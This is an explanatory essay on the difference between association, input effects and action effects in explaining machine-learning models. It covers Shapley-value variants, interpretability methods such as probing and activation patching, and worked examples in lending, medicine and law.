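The conditional rule avoids impossible inputs, but an analyst has to estimate how the inputs are related. With d inputs, this can require estimating 2ᵈ distributions. Averaging over matching cases in the data often fails. If a patient's exact blood pressure is unique in the data, she is the only matching case. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when every input has a unique value, all inputs get equal credit, whatever the model. Counting similar values as matches solves this, but the credits then depend on how similar the values have to be.

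### Causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed another way to use causal knowledge. Their asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional rule but average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If X₂ causes X₁ in the two-input case, x₂ must join first, and the credits become 0.2 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂.

For the student in the study-hours example, the only permitted order is motivation, hours, mastery. The credits are +4, +0.5 and −1, and they are easy to interpret. Her motivation is one unit above average, which adds 4 marks in total. She studied half an hour more than her motivation predicts, which adds 0.5 marks, and mastered half a unit less than her hours predict, which subtracts 1 mark.

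In the census data, sex had a fairly small ordinary conditional credit but the largest asymmetric credit, about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. The asymmetric method added sex before marital status, occupation and working hours, so sex received credit for the information it carries about them.

An auditor can also reverse the order. In simulated college admissions, Frye, Rowat and Feige added department choice before gender because they considered differences due to department fair. Gender then got no credit when department explained the whole gap between men and women, but it got some when men also benefited from referrals that were not in the data.

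Heskes and colleagues identify two weaknesses of asymmetric values, one of which appears when X₁ and X₂ are related only through a hidden cause. Neither comes first, so both orders count and x₂ gets 0.4 again. The causal rule correctly gives x₂ nothing, because setting X₂ would not change X₁ or the prediction.

The second weakness is that credits can jump when an analyst adds an arrow of zero strength. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is "yes", and 0 otherwise. When the prediction is 1, each input gets a credit of 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the credits become 0 and 0.5, although the data and the model have not changed.

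*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which applies asymmetric Shapley values to genetic data, states that the order of the inputs makes no difference under the marginal rule. This is true when the prediction is a sum of separate terms, but the order does matter in the same example, where the marginal and conditional rules agree because the inputs are independent.

### What "interventional" means

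Many papers and programs call the marginal rule "interventional". The name comes from the argument for setting entries and is accurate in that sense. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes the rule as the do-operator applied to a "flat causal graph", in which no input affects another. But a reader who knows that interventions reveal causal effects may think interventional SHAP values show what would happen if someone changed an attribute in the world.

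Heskes and colleagues chose the name "causal" for their own values because "interventional" was already taken. The resulting vocabulary is as follows:

| Rule | Other names | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Observational, on-manifold | Co-occurrence |
| Marginal | Interventional, unconditional, off-manifold | Input effect |
| Causal | do-Shapley | Action effect on the prediction |

The levels describe the averages v(S), from which each credit is then computed. Even the causal rule concerns the prediction, not the outcome.

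The ambiguity persists in recent work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends interventional Shapley values for both debugging and causal reasoning, assuming that one can change each input independently. That is true of the values entered into the model, but not of students' actual hours and mastery.

### What current software computes

The SHAP package's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.52.0 to 28 May 2026. The package offers two methods for models made of decision trees. The "interventional" method uses the marginal rule with a background dataset. The "path-dependent" method weights each branch of a tree by the number of training cases that went down it, so it needs no background dataset.

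SHAP's current documentation lists the default as "auto". An older version listed "interventional", or the path-dependent method if the user supplied no background data. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases default to the marginal rule. The shapiq package defaults to the path-dependent method for trees, so an analyst who switches packages may get different credits for the same model.

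The path-dependent method is not a reliable substitute for the conditional rule. In the LSD example, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues found that its results were closer to the marginal credits than to the conditional ones. Kumar and colleagues point out that it also can't credit a variable outside the model, because the trees contain no information about that variable.

Researchers disagree about which rule is standard. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional version the most common, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional version has become standard. A report of "SHAP values" is therefore incomplete unless it states which rule was used.

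Much of the recent work makes the conditional rule more practical. The second of those papers estimates the conditional averages with foundation models for tables, which are trained in advance on many datasets. Existing packages for conditional importance do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees. *Semiparametric Inference* develops the theory for quantifying uncertainty in a measure that summarises importance across a whole dataset.

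*shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that computes conditional, asymmetric and causal Shapley values. For the causal version, the user sorts the inputs into causally ordered groups and states whether the inputs within each group share a hidden cause. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) proposes intervening on the arrows of a causal graph instead of its variables.

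## The same distinction inside neural networks

A neural network computes its prediction in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and passes them on. Researchers can read these activations or overwrite them, so the three levels apply inside the network too.

Suppose a small network for the study-hours example computes three activations from hours x, mastery m and motivation z:

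- h₁ = −x + 2m
- h₂ = 3z
- h₃ = x

It returns h₁ + h₂, which is again −x + 2m + 3z, and ignores h₃. Among the students, each extra unit of h₃ goes with a prediction 2.5 marks higher on average. But overwriting h₃ with a higher value does not change the prediction. If a student actually studies an hour longer, h₃ and the prediction both rise by 1 on average, but the prediction rises because of h₁, which includes her extra mastery.

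### How researchers read and edit activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from activations. To probe for sentiment, researchers

1. run the network on texts that people have labelled positive or negative,
2. record the activations in one layer,
3. train a classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label from these activations, and
4. test the classifier on new texts.

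Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a probe that reads sentiment from layer 12 with 92 per cent accuracy. This shows that sentiment is decodable, meaning that an outside classifier can extract it. The concept co-occurs with a pattern of activations, but the network may not use that pattern, as with h₃.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two other ways a probe can mislead. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the concept, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A sufficiently flexible probe can also score well by exploiting noise.

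To find out whether the network uses a pattern, researchers change it and let the later layers finish the calculation. They do this in three main ways:

- **Ablation** removes something, for example by setting an activation to zero or to its average.
- **Activation patching** copies activations from one run into another. A researcher might record a layer's activations for a positive review, insert them while the network processes a negative one, and see whether the output becomes more positive.
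- **Steering** adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activations a, so that a becomes a + αv. With a sentiment direction, a larger α should make the network's text more positive.

All three methods change a value inside the network and rerun it, so they measure input effects at that point. They can also produce activations that no real text would, so the objection to impossible inputs applies here too.

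*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports an ablation of this kind. A single direction captured most of the difference between positive and negative texts. Removing it while a model classified film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank eliminated 76 per cent of the model's accuracy above chance. If a model were right 90 per cent of the time on a task where guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, such a loss would reduce its accuracy to about 60 per cent. Removing the direction only at commas caused nearly half of the loss. Commas have no sentiment, so the model must have been storing a summary of the preceding words at punctuation marks.

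### A board game in which probe and edit agree

The two kinds of evidence agree most clearly in work on Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board in which players capture each other's discs by enclosing them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without any description of the board. A non-linear probe could still recover the state of the board from the network's activations, though linear probes did poorly. Editing the activations changed the predicted moves.

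*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why linear probes did poorly. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, whereas earlier probes had looked for black, white and empty squares. A linear probe can't convert between the two because the conversion depends on whose turn it is. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" were 99.6 per cent accurate on 1,000 new games, compared with 75 per cent for those trained on colours. Always choosing the most common state of each square gives 62 per cent.

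They then used the probe's directions to edit the network. In each of 1,000 unfinished games, they picked a disc and added the "mine" or "yours" direction for its square in every layer, to make the network treat the disc as the other player's. They compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board and counted every wrong or missing move. The edit reduced the average number of errors per game from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

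The probe therefore found directions that the network uses, but this doesn't show that every prediction depends on a complete representation of the board. Late in the game, the network often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the whole board correctly. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

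*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the result to several other models, whose representations could be matched to board positions with up to 99 per cent accuracy. This is further evidence of co-occurrence, because matching representations to positions doesn't change anything inside a model.

### A counting task in which they disagree

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a network to count between one and ten black shapes in an image without error. This type of network divides the image into patches and keeps a set of activations for each patch, plus a summary set from which it computes its answer. In the middle layers, a linear probe could read the count from the summary set with more than 90 per cent accuracy. But when Huang and Chang copied the summary set at these layers from an image with two shapes into the run for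 an image with one, the network still answered "one". Copying the summary set changed the answer only in the final layers.

In the middle layers, the opposite also happened for patches that contained a shape. Probes did badly on these patches, but when the researchers took the activations of a square from an image that also contained a rectangle and inserted them for the same square in an image where it was alone, the answer changed from one to two. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from these patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching no longer had any effect. The pattern held in 20 pairs of images.

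Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the network is still adding information from the patches to the summary. If so, the later layers may correct whatever the researchers inserted. The failed edit therefore shows only that replacing the summary isn't enough by itself to change the answer, not that the network doesn't use the summary. The low probe scores also call for caution, because each probe had only about 750 training images for 768 activations and might have done better with more images.

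Recent studies of language models have found similar mismatches. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that uses Gemma-2-9B's activations to predict whether a statement is true. The features most closely aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12 per cent with those that mattered most to the model's output. Ablating features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27 per cent of the outputs. Ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. The probe therefore picked up some features that the model uses, but ablation was needed to identify which ones.

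A network can also store information in a different place from where an edit works. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a probe pointed to a broad region, layers 0 to 15, while layer 5 was the one that mattered for interventions. In a second model, BAGEL, the probe identified particular layers, but editing those layers along a single direction had no effect.

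Steering can also fail because a direction affects too much. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that a probe could read a signal of certain failures in a medical language model, but steering could not correct them. The probe's confidence about a case was unrelated to how much steering changed it (the correlation was −0.002). About 88 per cent of the signal was shared with activity that the model needed for the task, and erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The model did use the direction, but for more than one thing. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports small tests of seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including using the probe's own. All seven changed the output, but none changed it as intended.

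*Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining a probe with steering, which is a stronger test than either alone. The combination can be convincing when both succeed, as they did in the Othello study.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the estimand behind each claim about a network and to support it with evidence from the matching rung of Pearl's ladder. For a network that rates reviews, the three rungs correspond to these questions:

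- **Association:** Does a certain pattern of activations go with positive reviews?
- **Intervention:** Does changing the pattern change the ratings, on average over a set of reviews?
- **Counterfactual:** Would this particular review have received a different rating if the pattern had been different?

A probe answers the first question, and ablation, patching and steering answer the second. Joshi and colleagues apply the same test to three popular methods. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Automatic description uses a language model to describe what activates a feature. Circuit discovery is the search for a small part of the network that accounts for some behaviour.

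| Method | What researchers would like to conclude | What the evidence supports | Rung of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the one true set of concepts. | Combining a few features at a time reproduces the activations well. | Association |
| Automatic descriptions | The feature stands for the concept in the description. | The description predicts which new texts activate the feature. | Association |
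| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour. | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts. | Intervention |

Evidence from the right rung can still fit several explanations. If patching one circuit changes an output, patching another might change it too, so the experiment shows that the circuit is sufficient but not necessarily the only one. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, because quite different sets of features can reproduce the activations equally well. Joshi and colleagues therefore also ask researchers to say which alternatives their evidence doesn't rule out.

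To see how often papers' wording claims more than their evidence supports, Joshi and colleagues had a language model classify 186 claims from 50 papers, with some human checking. In 53.5 per cent of the 185 claims it could score, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method reaches. The share drops to 47 per cent if phrases such as "the circuit" are counted only as names. When seven language models repeated the classification with fixed instructions, their shares ranged from 34 to 66 per cent, so the figure depends heavily on which model classifies the claims. The instructions for classifying papers put the word "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. They stress that the survey is about wording and doesn't show that the findings are unreliable.

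They may also overstate how hard the counterfactual rung is to reach. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask whether it would have answered "Rome" if layer 5 had contained the activations for the Colosseum. They say this requires a structural model, not just ordinary patching. But a network without randomness is already a complete set of structural equations, and one can simply rerun it, as Duey noted of models in general. It is harder to tell what the inserted activations represent. If the answer becomes "Rome", those activations might represent the city, the country or only the name of the monument.

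### The pragmatic reply

Some researchers prefer to judge a method by whether it works. Joshi and colleagues report that in 2025 Neel Nanda (first author of the linear Othello study) and others argued for choosing test tasks on which success would bring researchers closer to an ultimate goal, and measuring progress by results on those tasks. On this view, it doesn't much matter whether a steering direction is "really" the network's concept of sentiment, as long as it reliably makes reviews more positive.

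Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test is informative only if it carries over to other cases. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes built on sparse autoencoders that fail on new kinds of data. If researchers know which assumptions a result depends on, they know what to check before relying on it. For example, if sentiment and topic always changed together in the training texts, no method could have separated them, and the result is likely to fail on texts where they don't.

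The pragmatic view is sound when the test closely resembles the use. Someone who only wants to flag negative reviews needs a probe that predicts well on future reviews, whether or not the network uses what the probe detects. Joshi and colleagues praise a paper on probes for monitoring a model in production because it reports only how well the probes perform. Their answer is stronger when conditions will change or when someone plans to edit the network. But it is still unproven in practice, since they acknowledge that testing the framework's predictions in advance remains future work.

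### Differences in what a text is about

Every rung of Joshi and colleagues' ladder concerns the network. Their interventions change prompts, activations, learned features or weights. They assume that concepts in the world give rise to texts, but they use this assumption to look for those concepts in the activations. No rung covers what would happen to the output if someone changed the world.

Suppose a network predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews. Replacing "terrible" with "excellent" in a review is an intervention on the prompt. If the restaurant instead hires a better cook, diners may write reviews that both praise the food and forgive the slow service. If owners learn how the network scores reviews, they may ask guests to use certain words. Retraining the network on those reviews would change its weights in ways that editing one direction does not reproduce. Even if we knew exactly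 how the network responds to each text, we would not know which texts people will write. Oh and Jin argue that a faithful explanation of a model can fall short of knowledge about the world, and their argument applies here too.

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, studied how differences in a diner's experience affect a network's rating. They define the causal concept effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ as

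E[f(text) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(text) | do(C = c)],

where f is the network. This is an action effect on the prediction, and C is something like the quality of the food, which is not itself an input. To estimate it, they asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 real reviews as if one aspect of the visit had been different and everything else the same. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". This gave 15,089 texts in all, and five people rated each from one to five stars.

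Because people rated the texts too, the effect on readers' ratings can be compared with the effect on those of a network, here the language model BERT after training on 1,755 of the texts:

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Readers' rating | Network's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the network has captured the real effects. This is fair for food and noise, but the network reacts almost 50% more strongly to better service than readers do. The ratings also come from people who read the reviews, not from the diners. And since the crowdworkers kept the other aspects fixed, the figures leave out any influence of good food on how a diner describes the service, so they are closer to direct effects than to the effects of having a better cook.

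The dataset was mainly meant to test methods that explain a network in terms of concepts. Almost none beat a very simple method, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and takes the difference between the network's predictions for the two reviews. A method that uses probes to erase a concept from the activations matched the simple method on the direction of the effects, but not on their size.

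*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) lets a change to one variable spread to others before the text is written. The researchers first specify structural equations for an invented world. In one of their three datasets, an applicant's gender affects education and work experience, which in turn affect how qualified the applicant is. GPT-4o writes a personal statement from the resulting values. To change the gender, the researchers keep all the noise terms, recalculate everything that depends on gender, and have GPT-4o write the statement again with the same background details and outline. The difference between a network's predictions for the two statements is the effect of the change, including the part that passes through education and work experience.

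They tested eight explanation methods on five models. For explanations of single cases, the best method again looked for a similar text with the desired value of the concept. It searched other generated texts and used a network trained on the task to judge similarity. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it ordered the effects correctly in 74 per cent of comparisons. Erasing a concept from the activations had an error of 0.65 and got 46 per cent of comparisons right, about the same as guessing. They could test erasure only on the dataset about diseases and on models whose activations they could access. Even cleanly removing a concept from a network can therefore be a poor guide to how the prediction would change if the concept were absent from the patient's story.

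The disease dataset also shows the difference between an action's effect on a model's predictions and its effect in the world. In this dataset, the disease causes the symptoms, so giving a patient a headache or taking it away has no effect on the disease. Adding or removing the headache still changed the predictions of all five models, by between 0.36 and 0.53 when Toker and colleagues added up the changes in the probabilities of all the diseases. In the dataset on violence against nurses, gender does affect the outcome, with a true effect of 1.27 on the same scale. In three models trained on the data, the effect of gender was 1.31, 1.19 and 0.74, so models trained on the same texts did not always respond to a change of gender as strongly as the outcome did.

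These comparisons are possible because the researchers wrote the equations and could produce both versions of every text. Real data usually contains only one version of each text. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, instead look for patterns of independence between a network's predictions and features that people have labelled. They tested this on images of simple shapes, using a classifier that depended only on vertical and horizontal bars. Triangles often appeared with horizontal bars, so triangles were associated with the predictions but had no effect on them. Even when they left horizontal bars off the list of features, their method correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause and attributed the association with triangles to a hidden common cause.

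Sani and colleagues then applied the method to a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 240 images and seven findings from radiologists' reports. The method most consistently identified partial lung collapse, cloudy areas and fluid around the lung as possible causes of the predictions. These are medically plausible, but they are weaker evidence than the test with shapes, because nobody knows which findings the network responds to. Checking would require pairs of X-rays that differ only in one finding and its consequences.

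## Deciding which level a question requires

A lender forecasting losses, a programmer checking a model and a borrower thinking about a second job could all ask, "What does income do to the risk of default?" Each needs a different quantity, and asking five questions in order will identify it.

1. Is it about the score or the outcome? A predicted risk is a number that a program returns today. Whether the borrower repays becomes clear only over the next few years.
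2. Is the value found, entered or brought about? The lender finds borrowers with different incomes in its records, the programmer enters a different income, and the borrower would bring about a higher income by working more.
3. What may change along with it? When the programmer changes one entry, the others stay as they are. When the borrower earns more, her savings may grow too. An answer that holds her savings fixed is a direct effect.
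4. Is it about a population or about why one case went as it did? "Would higher pay reduce defaults among such borrowers?" asks for an average. "Would this borrower have repaid if she had earned more?" is about one person whose result is known, so the answer must keep whatever was particular to her, such as an illness.
5. Will using the answer change the setting? If the lender turns more people away, or borrowers adapt to the model, later data will come from a different process.

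The answers to the first two questions pick out a row of this table:

| The value is | The question is about | Level | Estimand | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| found | the outcome | Co-occurrence | E[Y ∣ X = x′] − E[Y ∣ X = x] | Records from the population in question |
| found | the score | Co-occurrence | E[Ŷ ∣ X = x′] − E[Ŷ ∣ X = x] | Such records and the model's prediction for each case |
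| entered | the score | Input effect | f(x′, others) − f(x, others) | Access to the model |
| entered | the outcome | Action effect of the entry | E[Y ∣ do(entry = x′)] − E[Y ∣ do(entry = x)] | Knowledge of how people act on the score and what that does |
| brought about | the score | Action effect on the prediction | E[Ŷ ∣ do(X = x′)] − E[Ŷ ∣ do(X = x)] | The model, and a trial or causal assumptions about its inputs |
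| brought about | the outcome | Action effect on the outcome | E[Y ∣ do(X = x′)] − E[Y ∣ do(X = x)] | A trial, a natural experiment or adjustment for confounders |

The remaining answers refine the estimand. For a direct effect, the formula must also set the mediators' values. For a particular kind of person, each average needs a further condition, C = c, where C contains only characteristics that the action can't change. For one case with a known result, the estimand is the outcome the case would have had under x′, given everything recorded about it, minus the outcome it actually had. Calculating this difference requires structural equations, unless the question is about the model's own output. If using the answer will change the setting, the evidence must come from the new setting, such as from a pilot.

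Chen and colleagues distinguish explanations that are "true to the model", which describe the effects of changing the model's inputs, from those that are "true to the data", which describe which values occur together. Neither covers the effects of actions in the world, which someone who plans to act needs to know.

### A loan applicant

Suppose a lender predicts the risk of default, in per cent, as

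20 + 0.5 × loan − 0.4 × income − 0.6 × savings,

with all amounts in thousands of pounds, and accepts anyone whose predicted risk is at most 10. An applicant wants to borrow 20, earns 30 and has savings of 5. Her predicted risk is 20 + 10 − 12 − 3 = 15 per cent, so the lender refuses.

She might ask "What if I state a higher income?", perhaps because she isn't sure whether a bonus counts. This question is about how an entry on the form affects the score. With an income of 40 on the form, the prediction is 11 per cent, and the lender still refuses.

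She might instead ask "What if I earn more?" Suppose she saves a fifth of any extra income. After a year at an income of 40, her savings are higher by 2, and the predicted risk is 20 + 10 − 16 − 4.2 = 9.8 per cent. The lender now accepts her. This calculation requires knowing how much of her extra income she saves, which the model does not contain.

Neither figure shows how much her real risk would fall if her income rose. Income may have a large weight in the model because well-paid people tend to have secure jobs. If she raises her income to 40 by taking on insecure evening work, her risk may fall by less than 5.2 points, or not at all. To find out, a lender needs evidence on how repayment changes when people's incomes rise in that way.

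### A forecaster planning staff

A clinic decides each evening how many nurses to call in for the next day. In its records, ten more phone calls than usual on one day are followed by four more patients than usual the next day. After a day with 60 extra calls, the clinic should expect 24 extra patients, and if each nurse can see 12 patients, it needs two more nurses.

This question is about how calls co-occur with the outcome. The forecaster isn't proposing to change the number of calls, so it doesn't matter that blocking them wouldn't reduce the number of patients. A causal study would cost money and wouldn't improve the rota. The forecaster needs recent records from the same clinic, preferably with a test on days not used to fit the model.

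Calling in more nurses probably won't change how many people fall ill. But if the clinic lets the extra nurses answer the phone and advise callers with colds to stay at home, fewer patients will come in for the same number of calls, and the forecaster will have to re-estimate the relationship between calls and patients.

### A firm choosing whom to offer a discount

A shop makes £20 on each sale, or £15 after a £5 discount. Its model predicts who will buy, and the marketing department proposes to send the discount to the customers with the highest predictions. Suppose the true figures are:

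| Customers | Buy without a discount | Buy with a discount | Change in profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 80% | 82% | −£3.70 |
| Occasional | 30% | 45% | +£0.75 |
| Former | 5% | 7% | +£0.05 |

The department would pick the regular customers, on whom the discount loses most. Without it, a regular customer brings in 0.80 × £20 = £16 on average, and with it 0.82 × £15 = £12.30. The shop needs the action effect of the discount on purchases for each kind of customer:

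E[Y | do(discount), C = c] − E[Y | do(no discount), C = c].

Past records may not show how a discount affects purchases. Suppose the shop has sent discounts only to former customers, and they bought less often than the regular customers who received none. A model trained on these records could return a lower prediction when someone enters "discount", even if discounts increase purchases. Adding customer type as an input wouldn't help, because no regular customer received a discount, so the records contain no evidence of how regular customers respond to one (a failure of positivity). To measure the effect, the shop should offer discounts at random within each group for a few weeks.

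The average for the group of occasional customers is enough to choose a policy, without answering the counterfactual question of which individuals would have bought anyway. The policy may not last, though, since regular customers who hear of it might buy less often in order to qualify.

### An auditor looking for proxies

An auditor suspects that a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for race. Race isn't an input to the model, so its input effect is zero whether or not the model uses a proxy. To find a proxy, the auditor needs evidence at two levels. An input must be associated with race in the records (co-occurrence), and the score must respond to that input (input effect). If the make of applicants' phones is associated with race but has no weight in the model, the model isn't using it as a proxy.

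When a score is the sum of separate terms, the auditor can multiply an input's effect on the score by the difference in how common that input is between the groups. Suppose the model adds 50 points for certain postcodes, where 70 per cent of white applicants and 20 per cent of Black applicants live. Postcode then contributes 50 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 25 points to the difference between the groups' average scores. The auditor should also check how well all the inputs together predict race, because several weak proxies can predict it well in combination.

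The 25 points don't show why people live where they do, or whether postcode predicts repayment for reasons unrelated to race. They also don't show what the lender intended, which now matters more in the United States. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the new rule took effect on 21 July and states that the act does not cover disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that a lender is still liable if it intentionally discriminates by using a neutral criterion as a proxy, and that lenders may still test for proxies themselves.

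On the CFPB's reading, the auditor's result would not be enough to show a violation. Evidence of intent would have to come from the model's builders and their documents. The rule may not survive a challenge that the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts filed in federal court on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

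### Pneumonia and asthma

Caruana (2017) describes a well-known case from the mid-1990s, when he and other researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Doctors could then treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics and admit the others to hospital. Neural networks predicted best. But a program that learns readable rules had learned from the same data the rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which made asthma appear protective. Because the researchers could not see what the networks had learned, they used a less accurate logistic regression.

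The pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered pneumonia patients with asthma in great danger and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. These patients also tended to seek help sooner. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues later returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so that doctors can read each one, and found more patterns of the same sort. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a conference talk, a history of chest pain or heart disease also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers believe the old neural network had learned this without their noticing.

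People often tell the story as one of correlation mistaken for causation, but that isn't quite the error. Suppose the chances of dying are:

| Patients | With the usual care | If sent home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 25% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 12% |

The death rate is 5 percentage points lower among patients with asthma, and entering "asthma" lowers the model's predicted risk of death by 5 points. The total effect of asthma might also be to lower the risk of death by 5 points, if asthma leads to earlier and more intensive care. All three levels could therefore give the same answer, but a doctor who used it to send patients with asthma home would still cause some deaths by depriving them of that care.

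The doctor isn't deciding whether the patient should have asthma. The action at issue is the admission, and asthma belongs in the condition C:

E[death | do(send home), asthma] − E[death | do(usual care), asthma] = 25 − 5 = 20 points.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) similarly describes the case as a model being applied to the wrong question, because the users wanted to know what would happen if they departed from the usual practice of admitting such patients.

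The hospital's records may not be enough to answer that question. If doctors never sent a patient with asthma home, the 25 per cent figure is not in the data, and neither a larger network nor a more readable model can recover it. A trial that sent such patients home at random would be unethical, so the evidence would have to come from places with different admission rules or from medical knowledge about untreated pneumonia.

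Caruana, Lou and colleagues' remedy was to change the model's weights for asthma and for other terms that looked wrong. The 2023 paper objects that this patches the model without correcting the question. The invented figures support the objection, because setting the weight of asthma to zero raises the prediction from 5 to 10 per cent, still far below 25. The edited number therefore estimates neither the risk under usual care nor the risk at home. The edit still makes the model less dangerous, and the readable model made it possible to notice the problem.

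Whether the original model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accepts it as a good model for health insurers, but not for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the care they usually receive, and 5 per cent is the right answer to that question.

*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) warns more generally that a low predicted risk is no reason to treat a patient less, since the risk may be low because similar patients received good treatment, either immediately or later. Acting on predictions can also make them false by changing practice. In the invented hospital, sending low-risk patients home would raise the death rate among patients with asthma to 25 per cent. A model retrained on the new records would rate them as high-risk, so doctors would admit them again and their death rate would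 fall to 5 per cent. The next model would then recommend sending them home again.

### When an entry has consequences

A programmer can try out values on a copy of a model without affecting anyone. In a deployed system, an entry can change a score, which can change a decision, which can change the outcome.

Suppose the school in the study-hours example asks students halfway through the term for their study hours and uses the model X + 3Z. The school tutors everyone with a predicted score below zero. Tutoring raises mastery by 1, which raises the exam score by 2 marks. A student with X = −0.5 and Z = 0 has a prediction of −0.5, so she gets a tutor. If she reports one hour too many, the prediction is 0.5, she gets no tutor, and her exam score is 2 marks lower than it would have been with tutoring.

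The input effect of the extra hour is +1, but the action effect of entering it is −2 exam marks. The action effect depends on the school's threshold and on how well the tutoring works. In the earlier example, a false report had no effect on the exam because nobody acted on the prediction. An auditor who tests a live system should therefore check how the test affects the people whose records it changes, or run it on a copy of the system.

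### Attributes that nobody can set

A borrower can try to raise her income, but she can't change her race or her date of birth. An expression such as E[Y | do(race = r)] has no definite value until someone specifies what the action would be, including whether the person would keep her parents, her neighbourhood, her schooling and the way people have treated her since childhood. Each choice describes a different imaginary person, and no experiment could produce any of them.

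A cause need not be something people can manipulate, since the moon causes the tides. Race does affect how people are treated. But the size of an effect depends on what else would differ along with the cause, and the main difficulty with race is deciding what that would be.

It usually helps to replace the attribute with something that someone can set. For an automated decision, that may be the entry for race on the form, and changing it gives an input effect. For a human decision, it may be what the decision-maker perceives. For example, a researcher can run a randomised experiment by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the replies. This measures how employers respond to a name that suggests a certain race when qualifications are equal. It does not measure any discrimination that affected the qualifications themselves.

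Age raises the same problem in a milder form. Nobody can make a borrower ten years older without changing the rest of her life. But a bank can ask what would happen if she applied ten years later, when her savings, health and job may all have changed. A government can ask what would happen if people received their pensions at 65 instead of 67, because it can change the rule even though it can't change anyone's age.

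Some questions about such attributes don't involve an action. For example, "Do older applicants get lower scores?" is about co-occurrence and has an exact answer.

### What the law asks lenders to explain

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU, the EU's highest court, interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit insufficient.

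The court held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. Paragraph 62 adds that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. This wording permits that kind of explanation but doesn't require it, so other kinds may also satisfy the law. The ruling binds courts in all member states that face a similar issue.

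The variation that the court describes is most naturally read as an input effect. An input effect also suits the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest a decision. If the company recorded the wrong income, the customer needs to know whether the correct income would have changed the result. Although "would have led" is counterfactual language, the company can find the answer by rerunning its model with the correct income.

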